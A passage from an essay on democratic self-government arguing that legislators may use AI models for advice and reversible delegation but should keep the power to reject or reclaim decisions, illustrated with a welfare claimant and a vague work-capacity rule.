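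Some people will reply that good government matters more than self-government. A legislature that leaves thousands of children in poverty is not obviously better than a machine that would feed them. This is a serious objection to giving self-government absolute priority, but citizens can get much of the benefit by letting machines advise them. Members of Parliament could use a model to estimate how many people each threshold would leave without an income, and to draft the bill once they had chosen. They would still have to understand the main choices and be able to reject the advice. If they passed a 900-page bill that none of them had read because a model recommended it, they would be approving legislation much as the officer approves targets.

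A community might also vote to let a machine set the threshold. Legislatures already leave many decisions to agencies and central banks, and this is compatible with self-government as long as later legislatures can take the power back. A permanent transfer is different because it would take the choice away from future citizens who never agreed to it. Mill argued that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, and the argument is stronger here, since today's voters would be giving up other people's freedom as well as their own. So the decisions reserved for citizens include whether to delegate, and citizens need to keep the practical ability to reverse that choice.

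This domain includes setting the threshold but not deciding Denise's claim. Her claim matters enormously to her, but an official who applies a clear rule to it makes no choice on the community's behalf. The distinction is harder to draw when the statute requires only that claimants not be "reasonably able to work". Whoever applies those words to 400,000 people a year is also deciding what the words mean. An official who reads them harshly affects her own 800 cases, and her colleagues may read them differently. A machine would apply one reading to every claim, perhaps without any member of Parliament noticing. Before the office hands such a rule to a machine, someone who answers to the voters should decide what "reasonably" means for people who can work on some days but not others.
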